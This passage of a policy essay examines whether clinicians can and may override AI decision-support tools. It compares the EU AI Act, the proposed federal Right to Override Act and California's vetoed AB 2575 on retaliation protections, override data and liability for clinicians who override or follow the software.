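Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute gives Green a different answer in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). He accepts that overseers are fallible and proposes checking them, as democracies check their officials. Other people would review the performance of the person who can change a decision. These reviewers would see many cases at once, so they could find the discrimination that the Commission's participants missed.

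A third reply is to ask what makes an overseer effective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. Intentions are easy to overlook, but a loan officer who shares the system's bias may not see anything to correct, even with the skill, time and authority to correct it.

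Green's first step is too sweeping as a claim about people in general, because the Allegheny call screeners and the most experienced readers of brain scans often resisted wrong output. But those successes depended on the task and the people, so they support his demand for evidence in each case. The Act's requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system gives regulators room to ask for such evidence, but it doesn't oblige a provider to run a trial with planted errors.

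### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave Green's worry about blame a name, the "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the person closest to it can end up protecting the technology, because people hold the operator responsible even though the operator had little control over what the system did.

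Two of Elish's examples are Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447. She doesn't deny that the operators and the pilots made serious errors, but she argues that public accounts dwelt on these errors and paid less attention to a control panel that showed the wrong thing, or to automation that handed the pilots a confusing aircraft without warning. Because the operators and pilots were the last people who could have prevented the accidents, it is easy to mistake them for the main cause.

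A duty to provide an override could enlarge the crumple zone. If a vendor can show that its product had a stop button and that the hospital trained nurses to use it, a nurse who did not press it looks more at fault. Pasquale's liability proposal, which treats products with an override more leniently, has the same weakness.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with part of this outside the AI Act. It requires member states to treat software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026 as a product, so its maker can owe compensation for a defect without having been careless. Another person's failure does not reduce the maker's liability to the injured person, so a patient harmed by defective software could recover the full amount from its maker even if a nurse should have overruled it. National law may let the maker seek a contribution from the nurse or the hospital afterwards.

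### The Right to Override Act

The American bills focus on the worker. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997) in October 2025. It covers anyone who employs health professionals or gives them admitting privileges, from hospitals to school nurses' offices. It also covers insurers, whose staff decide whether a plan will pay for treatment. Its definition of decision support includes models based on clinical guidelines as well as machine learning, so it would apply to hand-written rules like the Boston alert for digoxin.

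Employers would have to adopt a policy that keeps the software's output from replacing a professional's independent judgment. The policy must let professionals override an output "in a timely manner" when they judge this appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. This seems to rule out alerts like the nearly absolute block on prescribing warfarin with an interacting antibiotic. Such a block prevents dangerous orders but can delay treatment that a patient needs. The bill would favour the doctor's discretion in every case, regardless of the data on a particular alert.

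Training would have to cover how to use the software, when and how to override it, how its developers built it and what data they used, and where it may be biased or limited. Each employer would also have to set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including any union that represents the staff. The committee would meet at least every quarter to review how the policy is working and suggest improvements. The employer would have to review these suggestions and staff complaints about outputs that need frequent overriding, but the bill doesn't require it to act on them.

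The ban on retaliation is the most detailed part of the bill. An employer could not punish a professional for an override that complies with the bill. Punishment includes dismissal, a worse schedule, a poor performance review or a lost promotion. A separate clause protects people who complain about violations or discuss them with a colleague.

| What the employer may owe | Amount |
|---|---|
| Federal penalty for retaliation, per violation | up to $76,987 |
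| The same, for repeat violations | up to $769,870 |
| Statutory damages to a worker punished for an override | $5,000 to $20,000 |
| Statutory damages to a worker punished for complaining | $10,000 to $100,000 |

The worker could also recover lost pay, with damages of up to three times the loss. A court could order temporary reinstatement while the case continued. Employers could not use a contract signed before such a dispute to force it into arbitration.

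A professional who overrides wrongly would still face a malpractice claim. This limit is sensible, because protecting someone's job should not excuse harm to a patient. But the ban on retaliation protects only overriding. A nurse who is unsure about an alert could be disciplined if she follows it and it turns out to be wrong, while the bill would protect her if she rejected it. That gives her a reason to override more often, including when the software is right, which could raise both c and f in the override formula.

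The bill went to the Senate's health committee. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Protecting override data and learning from it

The U.S. Senate bill would also restrict the sharing of override data, which it defines as any data about whether people followed or departed from the software's output. Employers could not share such data about a named professional, or about a group small enough that its members could be identified. The bill makes exceptions for informing a patient about a care decision and for legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or other violations of law.

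If managers receive a list of nurses ranked by how often they reject the software, the nurses near the top will expect trouble, even if nobody has threatened them. They may start to follow advice they think is wrong. The record of overrides would then be less useful for repairing the software, because it would show agreement where the nurses had doubts.

Fixing a faulty rule rarely requires knowing who overrode it. The researchers in Boston needed the doctor's comment, the patient's chart and the logic of the alert. A hospital could remove the names, pool the results from all its wards and still find that the alert ignores eye drops. The bill expressly lets employers review how well the software performs. The restriction on small groups would cause more difficulty. If a ward has two nurses at night, a report on its night-time overrides would identify both, so the hospital would have to combine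 wards or shifts and might miss a fault that affects only one ward or shift.

Keeping individuals anonymous makes it harder to find out who overrides well. In the bail study, identifying the few judges who did better than the algorithm required figures for each judge. A hospital might want such figures to learn from its best nurses, or to retrain one who keeps rejecting correct sepsis warnings. The bill bans "sharing" such data but doesn't specify whether a ward manager may look at it, or whether showing a nurse her own record counts as sharing. Regulations would need to settle both questions.

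The exception for lawsuits also weakens the protection where professionals may fear exposure most. A doctor's record of overrides could still be disclosed in a malpractice case, where a reasonable decision may look reckless in hindsight. European law places more emphasis on traceability. For remote biometric identification, the AI Act requires the logs to record who confirmed each match.

American aviation has a workable compromise for a similar problem. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A hospital could likewise let an independent team read the full records and pass only anonymous findings to managers. Individual results would go only to the professional concerned, unless patients were in danger.

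### California's AB 2575

California's legislature came closer to enacting such protections. The California Nurses Association and the state's labour federation sponsored AB 2575, which Assemblymember Liz Ortega introduced in February 2026. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, Ortega said employers were pushing nurses to follow AI, putting them in a "double bind" in which they got the blame if they followed it and it was wrong, and risked retaliation if they overrode it.

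The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) describes a much broader early version of the bill, which forbade employers to use technology to replace a worker's professional judgment. It also required disclosure of each tool's purpose, training data, known biases and performance to workers and patients. The committee's April amendments removed the ban and the disclosures to patients. They also narrowed the protection against retaliation to cover only punishment "based solely on" overriding or relying on an output.

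The requirement to make disclosures to workers stayed in the bill until the end of August. On the 28th the bill got only 18 of the 21 votes it needed in the Senate, according to the legislative record published by CalMatters (2026). That day's amendments removed all the remaining disclosure duties. Three days later the Senate passed the bill with exactly 21 votes, and the Assembly agreed by 51 to 16.

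Two protections survived. The first was the ban on retaliation, which covered workers who relied on the software as well as those who overrode it. This is better designed than the federal bill because it doesn't make one choice safer for the worker than the other. Workers still had to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and follow the employer's written procedures. But an employer could not get around the ban with a written procedure that required everyone to accept the software's output.

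The second protection concerned lawsuits. In American law, a superseding cause is a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's mistake and an injury, so that the defendant owes nothing. Suppose that a program wrongly rates a patient with sepsis as low-risk and a nurse doesn't override it. If the nurse's failure counted as a superseding cause, the developer would pay nothing. AB 2575 barred developers and hospitals from using this defence. They could still argue that the nurse was partly at fault or that something else caused the injury, and the developer could argue that it had warned the hospital not to use the program for such patients. If a jury put 20% of the fault on the nurse, the developer could try to have its payment reduced accordingly.

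The clause was aimed at the moral crumple zone. It extended a 2025 law, AB 316, which prevents defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. With both in force, a developer could not have used either the AI's autonomy or the nurse's inaction as a complete defence. But the practical effect might have been modest. Courts generally don't treat a later mistake as a superseding cause if the defendant could have foreseen it, and research on automation bias makes a missed override very easy to foresee.

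| What a person needs in order to override usefully | EU AI Act | Right to Override Act | AB 2575 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| To notice the error | Design that lets overseers detect anomalies | Training on limits and bias | No duty, after the August amendments |
| Skill to judge it | Competent, trained overseers | Training on when to override | No duty |
| Time | No specific rule | Override "in a timely manner" | No duty |
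| A working means | Controls to override and stop | A policy that allows overriding | No duty |
| Permission | Authority from the deployer | A right to override and a ban on retaliation | A ban on retaliation |
| A route for the correction | Deployer monitors and tells the provider | Feedback and a quarterly committee | No duty |

### Nurses against hospitals and physician groups

Nurses' representatives argued that nurses need information about AI tools as well as permission to override them. Carmen Comsti of the California Nurses Association told Capitol Weekly that nurses have a duty to speak up for patients, but often don't know what goes into an AI tool and so "can't double-check" it. By that argument, the August amendments removed half of the bill, because a nurse could still have rejected a sepsis score but would have had no right to learn how often the score was wrong.

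The opponents included hospitals, insurers, technology companies and the California Medical Association, which represents physicians. They objected mainly to how the bill would treat bad overrides. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter from the coalition to senators, warned that workers would have "unrestrained authority" to override software without review. It said that hospitals would expose themselves to liability if they responded to a clinician's error with peer review, discipline or other remedial action. After the veto, the hospital association's *Bill Tracker* described the bill as prohibiting adverse action "even when a patient is harmed".

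Under the final text, an employer could still discipline a nurse for falling below the standard of care or breaking an ordinary written procedure, whether or not she had also overridden an alert, but it couldn't discipline her for the override itself. The hospitals overstated the effect of this rule, but they had a real concern. When a nurse wrongly rejects a warning, the same decision is often both an override and a clinical mistake. A hospital that disciplined her might then have to prove which of the two it was punishing, and some managers would avoid the dispute by doing nothing.

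The coalition's other argument is hard to reconcile with this one. In July the California Hospital Association's *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026) assured lawmakers that clinicians already "hold full authority over care decisions". If so, a rule against punishing them for using that authority should have changed little for hospitals. The two claims are consistent only if full authority means that a clinician may override first and answer for it afterwards. That is a reasonable arrangement, provided that reviewers assess the care itself and don't penalize the clinician simply for overriding the system.

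TechNet, a technology industry group, and its allies objected to the liability clause. According to CalMatters, they complained that the bill expected clinicians to use independent judgment but would not let developers argue that a failure of that judgment broke the causal chain. The bill did let defendants present evidence of the clinician's fault, which weakens this objection. The group also feared that small companies would keep useful tools out of California, and that protecting both overriding the software and relying on it would shelter almost any decision that involved it. The word "solely" would probably have led to some litigation on that last point.

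Cost was also a factor. State agencies estimated costs of $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year for the public health department and $3 million to $7 million for the Labor Commissioner, who would have handled complaints. They made these estimates before the August amendments, which removed much of the work.

### Whether permission is what workers lack

Both bills are based on the assumption that fear of the employer stops health workers from overriding machines, but the evidence for this is mostly testimony. The committee's analysis quotes the bill's author and the unions on pressure to defer, but gives no figure for how often employers punish an override. Prescribers don't seem afraid to override drug alerts, since they do it constantly. An emergency physician at Kaiser Permanente told Capitol Weekly that they often wanted to delete much of what an AI tool suggested about diagnosis and treatment.

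Nurses may be in a different position from physicians, because they have less standing and managers can more easily measure and direct their work. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, described another kind of pressure in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). Software scores her empathy, and she has struggled with it because her voice is hoarse. Protection from retaliation matters much more to someone in her position than to a senior doctor dismissing a pop-up. A survey asking nurses about automated advice they had thought wrong, what they did and what happened next would show how common the problem is.

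Removing workers' fear of their employers would help only with errors the workers have already recognised. Most of the physicians misled by wrong advice in the experiments had nothing to fear from an employer, but they did not see that the advice was wrong. Legal protection would also cover bad overrides. Nanji and colleagues judged only about half of the overrides they reviewed appropriate, so protecting similar decisions would cover nearly as many mistakes as corrections. This is a reason to pair legal protection with the kind of review hospitals use to repair their alerts, and the committee in the federal bill is at least a start.

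### The veto and the law that passed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on the last day he could act. According to Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), he objected in his veto message that the ban on retaliation would make the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards that are outside the office's expertise. The message did not discuss the liability clause, so his view of it is unknown.

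The legislature had tried to meet this objection. Under the final text, the commissioner had to decide only whether the employer had retaliated, not whether the worker had met the standard of care. This would work in some cases. If a hospital dismissed a nurse for departing from a protocol after she overrode an alert, the commissioner could check whether it had dismissed other nurses who departed from the same protocol when no software was involved. If no other nurse had done so, and the hospital said the override had endangered the patient, the commissioner could hardly judge its motive without assessing the care. Newsom's objection therefore has some merit, but lawmakers could answer it by sending the clinical question to a licensing board. The federal bill, which gives retaliation complaints to the Department of Labor, may need a similar arrangement.

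The same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, by Assemblymember Mia Bonta. According to Nonalgorithmic, the law requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed clinician's independent judgment when decision support informs care. It also bars AI from independently performing work legally reserved for licensed professionals. Bonta said in a statement carried by National Nurses United, "Technology should not replace human decision-making in health care." The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced the health measures under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call".

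Seven of the nine AI bills the unions wanted became law, Johnson reported. One forbids employers to rely only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone. Green's criticism applies here, since a manager could comply by approving every dismissal the software recommends, which would protect no one. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's labour federation, welcomed the signings but said, "We still have work to do, especially to regulate AI in healthcare."

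AB 1979 puts its duty on the institution, as the AI Act does, and doesn't specify what counts as a reasonable step. Regulators could accept a written policy telling clinicians to use their own judgment, or they could also ask whether clinicians have time to review the output and a working way to reject it. A hospital that routinely punished nurses for overriding software would have trouble showing that it had taken reasonable steps to preserve their judgment. AB 1979 might therefore supply some of the protection in the bill Newsom vetoed, although it would give a nurse who lost her job no clear right to get it back.
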